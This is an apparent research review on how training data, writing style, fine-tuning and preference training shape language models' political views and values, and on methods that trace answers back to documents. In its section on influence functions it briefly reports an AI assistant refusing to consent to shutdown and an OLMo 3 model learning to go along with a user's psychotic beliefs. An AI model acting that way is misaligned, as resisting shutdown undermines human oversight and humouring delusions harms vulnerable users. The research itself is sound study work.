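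Researchers can easily make the same mistake with opinions. Suppose that half the texts on a housing shortage call for rent control, and the other half are split equally among ten other measures. A model that matched these proportions would give rent control 50% and each alternative 5%. If it had to choose between rent control and one alternative on a questionnaire, it would pick rent control about 91% of the time. A researcher who compared this with the 50% share in the texts could wrongly report that the model strongly amplified the most common view.

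### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Krestnikov also trained models with 86 million parameters on text that contained two or four random errors for every right answer.

| Right to wrong | Share if the model matches frequency | Measured share | Measured share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

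(The first row is lower than 59.0% because this test used a looser selection of problems.) Right answers lost probability as they became rarer, but less than their frequency predicts. A log-odds line through the three points has a slope of about 0.6, or 0.8 for answers of equal length, and an intercept of about 0.25 in favor of right answers. The line therefore combines a dampened effect of frequency with a fixed advantage for right answers. Because each mixture had only two training runs, Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for right answers doesn't shrink as random errors become more common.

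When the errors followed a consistent rule, frequency largely determined which answer ranked first. The smallest model ranked the false answer first in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. These figures count only which answer ranked first, which exaggerates a skew in the same way as greedy decoding, so they aren't evidence of amplification.

The predictability of the errors also mattered. In one experiment with a 474-million-parameter model, a digit in the problem determined which of several wrong answers the training text used. The right answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was chosen at random. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model had moved toward the false system or was merely less sure of the right answer. Compared only with the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability.

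### From mathematics to opinions

Political positions resemble the consistent false rules more than the random errors. Supporters of budget cuts repeat much the same arguments from one article to the next, and opponents repeat theirs. If the mathematics results carry over, neither side gains much beyond its share of the text, and a model doesn't assign a coherent position less probability just because it rests on a mistake. A model might endorse a conspiracy theory with dozens of incompatible versions less often than the theory's frequency suggests, because it would be harder to predict which version comes next.

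Some opinions could also have an advantage because they agree with facts elsewhere in the training text. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the training text included steps that checked results across different kinds of problem. The right answer then beat a consistent false rule in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. A political claim that conflicts with statistics elsewhere in a corpus might be at a similar disadvantage. This is speculative, because Krestnikov reports only the pairwise measure for this experiment and most political disagreements can't be settled by checking one result.

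The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about how commercial models behave. The experiments show that equal frequency doesn't guarantee equal probability and that a rival claim's consistency matters, but they can't show how large the effect would be for a dispute over migration.

### Formal prose and reliable sources

Texts on the two sides of an issue can differ in style as well as in number. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects what a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces. Five texts in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on these texts, they counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from each style.

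The model favored newspaper style over social media style on 60.7% of test statements, and over the style of novels on 63.9%. Scientific reports had a similar advantage and were about even with newspapers. The model also favored correct spelling over poor spelling on 59.5%. Since each version of the facts appeared equally often, frequency can't account for these preferences.

When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version of the facts in 64.8% of cases. If a model matched the share of a view in similar contexts, it would have favored the version it had learned from novels.

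The size of the effect depended on the type of fact and the model. Newspapers were preferred over social media for 77.6% of birth dates but only 52.5% of employers. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models, reaching 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, while it was 57.2% and 60.1% in two Chinese models.

"Preference" may also be too strong a word. Llama 2 learned faster from newspaper and scientific text than from the other styles even when no facts conflicted. A birth date may be easier to learn from a plain sentence than from one that begins "Once upon a time", and the model may have learned nothing about which kinds of writer are reliable.

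A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues began each text with the name of an invented newspaper, so the sources differed only in name. Additional texts about one group of people supported one set of newspapers more often than the other. For a second group of people, the two sets contradicted each other and no other text supported either. On this second group, the model favored the newspapers that most of the additional texts had supported on the first. When the additional texts had supported both sets equally, the model showed almost no preference.

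Frequency therefore matters indirectly, because a source whose claims match common claims elsewhere can gain influence on subjects where its claims are no more common than competing ones. If this also happens in pretraining, articles from a newspaper that agrees with most of the corpus about dates and places might affect a model's politics more than an equal number of forum posts. The experiment tested only invented biographical facts, so this remains a guess.

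Two earlier papers proposed related mechanisms. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggested that models may learn, as a by-product of training, which texts are worth learning more from. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that a model groups writers with shared features into personas and can use a persona to predict what such a writer would say on a subject that never came up in the training text. If so, a question in the style of an economics journal might bring out economists' views, even on a subject their texts don't cover.

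Newer work has mostly studied conflicts between sources in the prompt rather than in training data. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favored more reliable sources when sources contradicted each other. Llama models tended to favor the first source, and GPT-4o often favored the last. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) offers a fine-tuning method that trains models to ignore repetition and keep their original source preferences, which suggests that repeating a claim in the prompt can otherwise override those preferences. It also found that models' stated preferences differ from their behavior.

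### Rankings of news outlets

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examines source preferences in twelve models from six developers. The researchers showed a model two news stories with the same content, labeled them with different outlets, and asked which better met journalistic standards. Several models strongly favored certain outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly.

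The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of the same news. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlet labels, the choices largely followed the labels, so models chose a right-leaning story more often when it appeared to come from a centrist or left-leaning outlet. Telling a model to ignore its preconceptions about outlets did little to change this. A model that seems to prefer left-leaning articles may therefore be responding more to the publishers' names than to the opinions in the articles.

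To see whether frequency explained how the models ranked news outlets, Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining corpora for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high.

This is good evidence against the idea that models favor whatever name appears most often beside a favorable phrase. It is much weaker evidence against an effect of viewpoint share, because the researchers didn't count how many documents took each stance. Suppose 80 of 100 documents about Fox News and journalistic standards criticized the network, while 10 of 40 about the BBC criticized the BBC. A model that matched viewpoint shares would rank the BBC higher even though it had fewer documents. Khan and colleagues could test this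 by running a stance classifier on the search results they already have.

They also had to use public corpora, because the developers of the tested models haven't released their own. Post-training also affects the rankings. Two of the models started from the same Llama base model but went through different post-training. The rates at which Meta's version chose different political news outlets had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, compared with 4 for DeepSeek's version.

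Khan and colleagues also found that models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its subject was medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision. A source's reputation in a corpus therefore depends at least partly on the subject. A newspaper may influence a model more on foreign policy than on farming.

### Views the training text never states

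Fine-tuning can also change a model's view on an issue that the new training text doesn't mention. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. They trained one version on right-leaning answers, another on left-leaning answers, and a third on balanced ones. The answers were written in dry academic prose and discussed only economics.

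A language model then scored how far left or right each version's answers leaned on other subjects. The version with right-leaning economics moved right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the version with left-leaning economics moved left. Answers on everyday subjects such as vacations and food shifted less. Answers to questions chosen to have no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

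Training on data that a business might use had nearly the same effect. Training on 62 questions about practical finance produced about three quarters of the average shift, and 50 answers about workplace policy produced about 90% of the leftward shift. The study's judge may have had its own lean, but multiple-choice questions without a judge showed the same pattern.

The size of the change is harder to assess. On OpinionsQA, a public set of opinion-survey questions, the partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The shift was also much smaller in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The extreme answers that Graham and colleagues highlight, including endorsements of racial pseudoscience, are ambiguous evidence of a change in ideology, because training on right-leaning economics raised the model's scores at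 both extremes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its hard-right score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 and its hard-left score from 0.11 to 0.31. Many of the prompts encouraged extreme content, so the training may have made the model more likely to comply, whether that content was right-wing or left-wing.

Tone alone can change which views a model expresses. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. The rewritten answers made the same claims as a plain scientific version, and made them equally often, but the model became considerably more credulous about health, alternative medicine and even the weather.

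Training on the balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced answers still have right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's default answers. This makes sense because a model that usually gives the left-wing answer should move right when trained on evenly split text.

Some of the spread may come from simple word associations. Right-trained versions were more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, which is hard to attribute to conservatism. In slides about the work, the researchers say that they don't know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt personas specific to the data instead of becoming uniformly right-wing. A version trained on the tastes of a snobbish classical music lover moved right on some issues and left on the environment.

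### First-person reactions

In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues tested the spread of beliefs more systematically in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote short reactions to everyday events from the standpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable, unlovable or capable. Each belief had about 343 reactions, and at most 1.2% of them contained a word that named the belief. They fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

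They then tested the models on other kinds of response, including how a person copes, what they remember and why they think an event happened. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. The models chose the reply matching the trained belief an average of 16.7% of the time before training, and 31% to 41% of the time afterward. A general shift toward negative or positive replies would explain only part of this increase. With that shift alone, the trained belief would have made up a third of the replies with the matching tone, but it made up 46% to 52%.

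The effect also appeared in tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

How the researchers presented the reactions also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of choosing the trained belief rose by 22.0 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 points when the same sentences described the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. So reporting or quoting a view weakens its influence but doesn't remove it, and quoted opinions can still affect a model even though the viewpoint share leaves them out.

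Wu and colleagues also replaced some of the reactions, either with reactions written from a different belief or with the same number of neutral ones. The reactions written from a different belief weakened the trained belief more, which fits the earlier evidence that relative share matters.

### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

The experiments on style, economics and first-person reactions started with finished models, so they don't reproduce the conditions of pretraining. The economics answers were all on one topic, came at the end of training and, in the slanted versions, had no opposing text in the same batch. When Graham and colleagues mixed the left-leaning answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the average shift fell by about half. The mixed right-leaning version differed significantly from the original model on only 2 of 10 subjects. In pretraining, 200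 answers would be among hundreds of millions of other documents, and there is no reason to expect them to change a model's views on criminal justice.

The experiments show which views a finished model associates with each other. Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. This produced most of the shift on economics and often moved answers on other subjects in the same direction, but much less. The model must have linked economic views with other political views before the fine-tuning began. The link most likely comes from pretraining, since people who favor lower taxes also write about crime and the environment, but GPT-4.1 had also been through post-training, which could have contributed.

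If such links form during pretraining, a view's share of the text on one issue can't fully predict how often a model endorses it. A model might oppose restrictions on migration partly because 54% of the texts on migration do, and partly because the corpus leans left on the environment and welfare. It would then lean left on most issues, even those where the text is nearly balanced. This would help explain how a model's views could correlate strongly with its corpus over eight policies without reflecting how the balance of the text differs from policy to policy.

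The closest evidence from pretraining is the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Training on documents about well-behaved AI also changed the model's choices in situations that none of the documents described, but training on documents about badly behaved AI did not. Those situations still concerned AI systems, so the experiment is weak evidence that a change in a model's views on economics would spread to its views on migration.

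Researchers could test that spread by training two small models from scratch on corpora that contain the same texts on migration, split evenly between left and right. In one corpus, 80% of the texts on taxes and spending would be left-wing, and in the other, 20%. If only the viewpoint share on migration mattered, both models would answer questions about it the same way. If the model trained on the 80% corpus leaned further left on migration, the difference would have to come from the texts about economics.

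## How far does post-training change views learned in pretraining?

The chatbots people use have all been through post-training, so a view's share of the pretraining corpus can predict their answers only if its effect persists after that stage. Supervised fine-tuning still moves a model toward the proportions in its training text, but that text is now a set of example answers. Preference training can change a model's views a great deal and still leave them correlated with the pretraining corpus.

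### How preference training reweights answers

Each answer has a reward, a number that estimates how much raters would like it. Preference training raises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the model's starting probabilities. For each answer the penalty is β × log(new probability / old probability), where β is a setting the developer chooses. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the reward minus the penalty must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

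new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent relation for direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for OLMo 3's preference training. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Suppose a model supports a proposal in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%, and supporting answers earn 2β more reward. This reward gap multiplies the odds of support by e², or about 7.4, so the split becomes about 92 to 8. If the model starts at 40 to 60, the same gap moves it to about 83 to 17, which reverses its majority view.

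A reward gap shifts the log-odds of an answer by the same amount wherever the model starts. If the reward for left-wing answers is 2β higher on every issue, the tilt a rises by 2 and the slope b stays the same. A model that began with RefinedWeb's left-wing shares, which run from 54% to 79%, would end with endorsement rates from 90% to 97%. The issues would keep their order, and the new rates would correlate with the old shares at above 0.99. Under Ceron and colleagues' coding, in which four of the eight policies are right-wing, the correlation would be 0.93. A model's endorsements can therefore correlate highly with the corpus even after a very large change in what it endorses.

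The reward gap may also differ between issues. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that developers build reward models from language models, so the reward models inherit their learned representations. If the gap in favor of a view were β times the log-odds of its share in the corpus, preference training would double the slope, and a 70% share would become 84%. Pretraining would then affect the result through both the starting probabilities and the reward.

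In theory, a slight preference among raters can produce a large shift. DPO assumes that raters choose the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2β is 0.2, which means raters choose the favored side in 55% of comparisons. That would be enough to turn a 60/40 split into 92/8 if the comparisons were about the proposal and training ran to its optimum. In practice, most comparisons aren't about politics, and training usually stops earlier.

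Raters may also prefer answers that take no side. Consider the model that opposes budget cuts in 42% of its answers, supports them in 18% and declines to answer in 40%. If the reward for declining is 3β higher than for either opinion, the model will decline 93% of the time and oppose the cuts 5% of the time. Opposition would still make up 70% of the answers that take a side.

### Political text in OLMo's post-training data

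Ceron and colleagues had both pretraining and post-training data for only one of the models they studied, OLMo 3. About 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right, compared with an average of 5.4% in the pretraining corpora, but the split between left and right was more uneven. The fine-tuning set had 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one (95% interval 5.75 to 6.90), and the preference set had 4.46 (4.17 to 4.80).

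The majority side in the post-training data was the same as in pretraining on all eight policies. Its share was significantly larger than in pretraining on five policies in the fine-tuning set (welfare, foreign policy, the environment, liberal society and migration) and on three in the preference set (welfare, liberal society, and law and order). The model's stances also kept their direction through post-training, and most grew stronger. They correlated with those in the fine-tuning set at 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) after fine-tuning, and with those in the preference set at 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) after preference training.

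These figures compare each version of the model with the data from its latest stage of training, so they don't show how well Dolma 3 still predicts the finished model's views. The rise from 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model to 0.96 is too small to interpret with eight policies. Stronger stances don't necessarily mean that the model's views changed. If fine-tuning only taught the model to follow instructions, the model would give fewer random answers, which would make its measured stances stronger.

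The study's document counts for the previous model, OLMo 2, show how the two kinds of data differ by issue. The table gives the left-wing share of the texts that take a position on each issue.

| Left-wing side | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning set | Preference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| For environmental protection | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| For a liberal society | 79% | 97% | 93% |
| Against restrictive financial policy | 78% | 77% | 89% |
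| For expanded social welfare | 77% | 92% | 89% |
| Against liberal (free-market) economic policy | 76% | 71% | 77% |
| For an open foreign policy | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Against restrictive migration policy | 59% | 84% | 68% |
| Against "law and order" | 58% | 69% | 61% |

The fine-tuning set leans much further left than the corpus on social issues but not on economic ones. The two columns correlate at 0.93 under the study's coding, but at only about 0.45 when every issue is coded as left-wing, as in the table. Under the study's coding, a fine-tuned model would therefore still appear to match the corpus even if it had completely replaced the corpus's views with those of the fine-tuning set.

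Much of the political text in post-training data may not be political argument. Texts about liberal society account for 58% of all the positions in OLMo 2's fine-tuning set, compared with 28% in its pretraining corpus. One of the most common topics among politically leaning documents in OLMo 3's fine-tuning set has the keywords "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". That topic isn't among the most common in Dolma 3. Some of these documents are probably answers that decline to generalize about a group of people. A classifier could reasonably label such an answer left-leaning, but training on it may teach a model more about when to decline than about civil rights policy.

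DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in the preference set, so if both answers in a pair lean left to the same degree, the pair doesn't push the model left. The ratio of 4.46 doesn't measure that difference.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's views on the Supreme Court cases and its post-training data, but this is weak evidence that the views came from pretraining. The fine-tuning set had relevant documents for only 15 cases and the preference set for only 10, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.51 for the first or 0.63 for the second to be significant. OLMo's correlations with Dolma were no higher than 0.63, so the test could easily have missed an equally strong relation with the post-training data.

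### Changing the post-training data

Bhatia and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data instead of looking for correlations. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the free-text answers as supporting, opposing or neutral.

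The same base model took different stances after training on WildChat and on Alpaca. On immigration, the smallest Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, its neutrality barely changed and its support for immigration rose by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model followed the same pattern. In each case, the model moved toward the dataset's majority stance. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

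This is good evidence that fine-tuning data can determine how often a model takes a side, but weaker evidence about which side it takes. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking positions, and Alpaca's may simply tend toward agreement. Among answers that take a side, the balance between support and opposition could still come from pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues left the influence of pretraining for later work.

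Next, they applied preference training with two common datasets and found that stances changed little. The chosen and rejected answers usually differed in tone or length but took similar positions, so the reward gap between the two sides was probably close to zero. Some changes were larger, though. For example, one of the three algorithms raised support on climate change by 27 points.

To create a larger gap, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answers were chosen, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were chosen, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. The reweighting formula predicts this kind of asymmetry, since a gap of 2β raises a stance from 50% to 88%, but from 10% to only 45%.

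The formula doesn't fit every result. It predicts that a larger β keeps a model closer to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues found this for PPO, an older algorithm with a separate reward model, but they found the reverse for DPO. One possible reason is that every comparison in their data favored the same side. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, and how far the model moves depends on the speed and length of training. PPO hardly changed the stances even with these one-sided pairs, so the effect of the same preferences can depend heavily on the algorithm.

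### When OLMo 3's values change

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through each stage of post-training. They gave it 43,960 requests that each bring two values into conflict, drawn from a list of 265 values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A language model judged how strongly each answer favored each value, and the researchers ranked the values by how often each one won. Few of these values are political, but the method shows when a model's priorities change.

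The largest changes came during the fine-tuning that turns the model into a chat assistant and during DPO. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during fine-tuning and then fell during DPO, which wouldn't happen if post-training only strengthened what the base model already had.

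They also tried to predict the changes during DPO from the data alone. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one, then measured how closely the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The average over the dataset predicted which values would rise or fall most, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, reports that a 1% sample of the data gave similar predictions.

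However, a drop in refusals after DPO explained most of the change. For many safety-related values, the answer that favored the value most strongly was a refusal, so these values all fell together when the model refused less often. The method may therefore have predicted one change in refusals rather than 265 changes in values. The researchers built a second test without refusals, but the changes were still somewhat related to refusal, which suggests a broader shift in caution. They call their overall results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive".

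Studies of models' political views have the same problem. Fine-tuning that makes a model decline more requests to criticize minorities will make its answers on civil rights look more left-wing, even if its answers to plain policy questions haven't changed.

Two further experiments show that the effect of preference training depends on the starting model. In one, reversing the labels in part of the DPO data, so that the model trained toward the rejected answers, changed the model more than the original labels did. The reversed labels pushed toward safety, as the earlier fine-tuning had, so the model moved more easily in the direction it had already been trained. In the other, the model became less safe although the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, apparently because even the chosen answers were less safe than its own. Similarly, a centrist model might move left if its training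 data preferred moderately left-wing answers to strongly left-wing ones.

### Does post-training sharpen views or set them?

This evidence may mean that post-training mainly sharpens views the base model already has. Ceron and colleagues favor this explanation because OLMo 3's stances had the same direction before and after post-training. Alternatively, post-training itself may determine a released model's views, which match the pretraining corpus because the post-training data lean the same way. OLMo 3's results are consistent with both explanations, since its pretraining and post-training data lean in the same direction on every issue.

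Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by combining different base models with different fine-tuning sets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model, separately on each model's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. The resulting models had more similar biases when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

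The base models showed very little of some of these biases. On one measure of the believability bias, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. So a bias can barely appear in a base model's answers and still depend, after fine-tuning, on which base model the developer started with. If political views behave the same way, the weak stances of base models don't show that the assistants built on them got their views from post-training. However, OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training text.

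*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a case between sharpening an existing view and creating a new one. It tested whether hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, change a model's choice. Four of the five base models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. The direction in the model's activations that produces the bias already existed in base models, but post-training made it three to five times as strong and reoriented it.

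Political views might depend more on fine-tuning data than cognitive biases do, because example answers can state a position outright. Post-training can also reverse a skew from pretraining, as it did for OLMo's gender skew in some occupations. A political version of the exchange would need two base models trained on corpora with clearly different balances of opinion, which the public corpora don't provide. It should also measure how often each model takes a side separately from which side it takes, since fine-tuning could control how often and pretraining could control which side.

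The OLMo 2 counts allow an easier test. In the pretraining corpus, the left-wing share is higher on free-market policy (76%) than on migration (59%), but in the fine-tuning set it is higher on migration (84%) than on free-market policy (71%). If the fine-tuned model leans further left on free-market policy, its views still follow the pretraining corpus. If it leans further left on migration, and the base model doesn't, the fine-tuning data have reversed the order. Question wording could skew a comparison of only two issues, but Ceron and colleagues already have answers from both the base and fine-tuned models and could compare all eight issues.

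## Can an expressed view be traced to particular documents?

Instead of comparing a whole corpus with a whole set of answers, researchers can start from one answer and look for the documents behind it. This is called training-data attribution. For a set of documents S in a corpus D, the effect of S on a view is

effect(S) = endorsement rate after training on D − endorsement rate after training on D without S

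Kandpal and colleagues measured how documents affect a model's knowledge of facts by deleting matching documents from C4 and training a new model. Doing this separately for each document in a corpus of 100 million would take 100 million training runs, so most attribution methods estimate the effect or substitute a measure that is easier to compute.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a document z on an answer is

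influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on z fastest. Training on z moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. ∇f converts the movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means that one more copy of z would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. The estimated change in log-probability from removing a copy is the same size with the opposite sign.

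H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but large models stop well before that. In practice, the score estimates how the finished model would change if it were trained slightly more on z while its parameters and predictions otherwise stayed close to their current values. This is a narrower question than how the model would have turned out if z had never been in its training data, and the researchers checked their scores only against the narrower question.

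Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior.

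*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses infini-gram's index to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each changed name breaks a match. Paraphrasing an opinion would break matches in the same way.

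Other methods compare a model's internal activations. Researchers take questions where the behavior appears, average the change in activations that training produced on them, and look for training documents with a similar change. This similarity doesn't measure a document's effect on the model either, so researchers have to test for one by retraining. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, researchers used this kind of method to rank OLMo 2's preference data, removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated the preference training.

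### Why a common view may have no influential documents

Suppose 1,000 documents state a view, and a model will express it as long as at least 900 of them are in its training data. Removing any one document leaves 999, so the model's answer doesn't change. Measured this way, each document has no effect, even though the model expresses the view because so many documents state it. Researchers would have to remove more than 100 at once to see the answer change.

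If the endorsement rate depends smoothly on viewpoint share, the individual effects are small instead of zero, but they can still be misleading. Take a model that matches its corpus exactly, so that with n texts in favor and m against, it supports the view with probability p = n/(n + m). One more text in favor raises the log-probability of support by about (1 − p)/n. With 1,000 texts against, this gives:

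| Texts in favor | Probability of support | Effect of one text in favor | Effects of all texts in favor, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.0091 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

Frequency completely determines the answers in this example, and removing all 9,000 texts in the last row would cut support from 90% to zero. Yet the more common the view, the lower the influence scores of its texts, both individually and in total. The total in the last row is so low because each score measures the effect of removing one text while the other 8,999 remain. Low influence scores are therefore weak evidence against an effect of frequency.

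High scores can mislead too. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes an OLMo 3 model that learned during preference training to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The training pair that scored highest for this behavior favored complying with a request, but the pair that scored lowest favored refusing one. Some document always ranks first, and its rank doesn't explain why the documents on the other side didn't outweigh it. For opinions, that explanation would have to involve how many documents are on each side or how strongly each one affects the model.

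### How influence is spread for facts and reasoning

Grosse and colleagues found that answers usually draw on many documents. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the text sequences they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. In their plots for eight of the largest model's answers, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1.

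The kind of document that most influenced an answer also changed with model size. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about coalition politics in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. If the same is true of political answers, the documents that most influence a large model's view of budget cuts may not mention budgets.

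Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They took two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

The answer appeared in a question's 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although a search found many of the needed steps elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one mathematical problem tended to influence others of the same type, which was mostly not true for factual questions. For problems about the slope of a line, for instance, the top documents often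 contained the general formula or code for computing the slope.

Ruis and colleagues scanned only 2.5 billion tokens, because ranking all the pretraining text for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. These models may therefore have relied on documents outside the sample. The researchers consider it unlikely that models look up simple arithmetic in rare documents, but describe their results as evidence rather than proof. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also from 2024, is another attempt to address the problem of scale.

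Sampling should be less of a problem for opinions. If 0.5% of documents take a side on restrictive financial policy, as in RefinedWeb, a sample of 5 million would include about 25,000 of them. Researchers could score the same documents for their influence on a model's answers about welfare, migration and the environment, with every answer coded in the same political direction. If the documents that made the left-wing answer more likely on one issue also did so on the others, the model would have learned something like a general political lean, just as it learns a general method for calculating slopes. If each issue had its own influential documents, as facts do, the share of documents expressing a viewpoint on that issue would be the better candidate for explaining the model's answer. The correlations across eight policies couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

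### Removing documents from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In the most direct recent test, Rosser and Lee (2026) searched OLMo 3's fine-tuning data for the documents behind seven of the model's behaviors, including leaning liberal, favoring China's government, presenting both sides, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. To reduce the compute needed for repeated training, they fine-tuned only a small set of parameters added to the 7-billion-parameter model, using about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full set.

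They scored every example for each habit using EK-FAC, activations, a language model judge, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations of answers with and without the habit). They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, fine-tuned again from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

For most habits, no method of choosing which examples to remove worked better than random selection. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Refusal was the clear exception: removing the selected examples reduced it, and adding such examples back made a model fine-tuned only on code start refusing. The probe also seemed to work for references to ethical frameworks,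 but the model trained without the examples it selected had failed to learn to act as an assistant at all, and scored like the starting model on every other habit.

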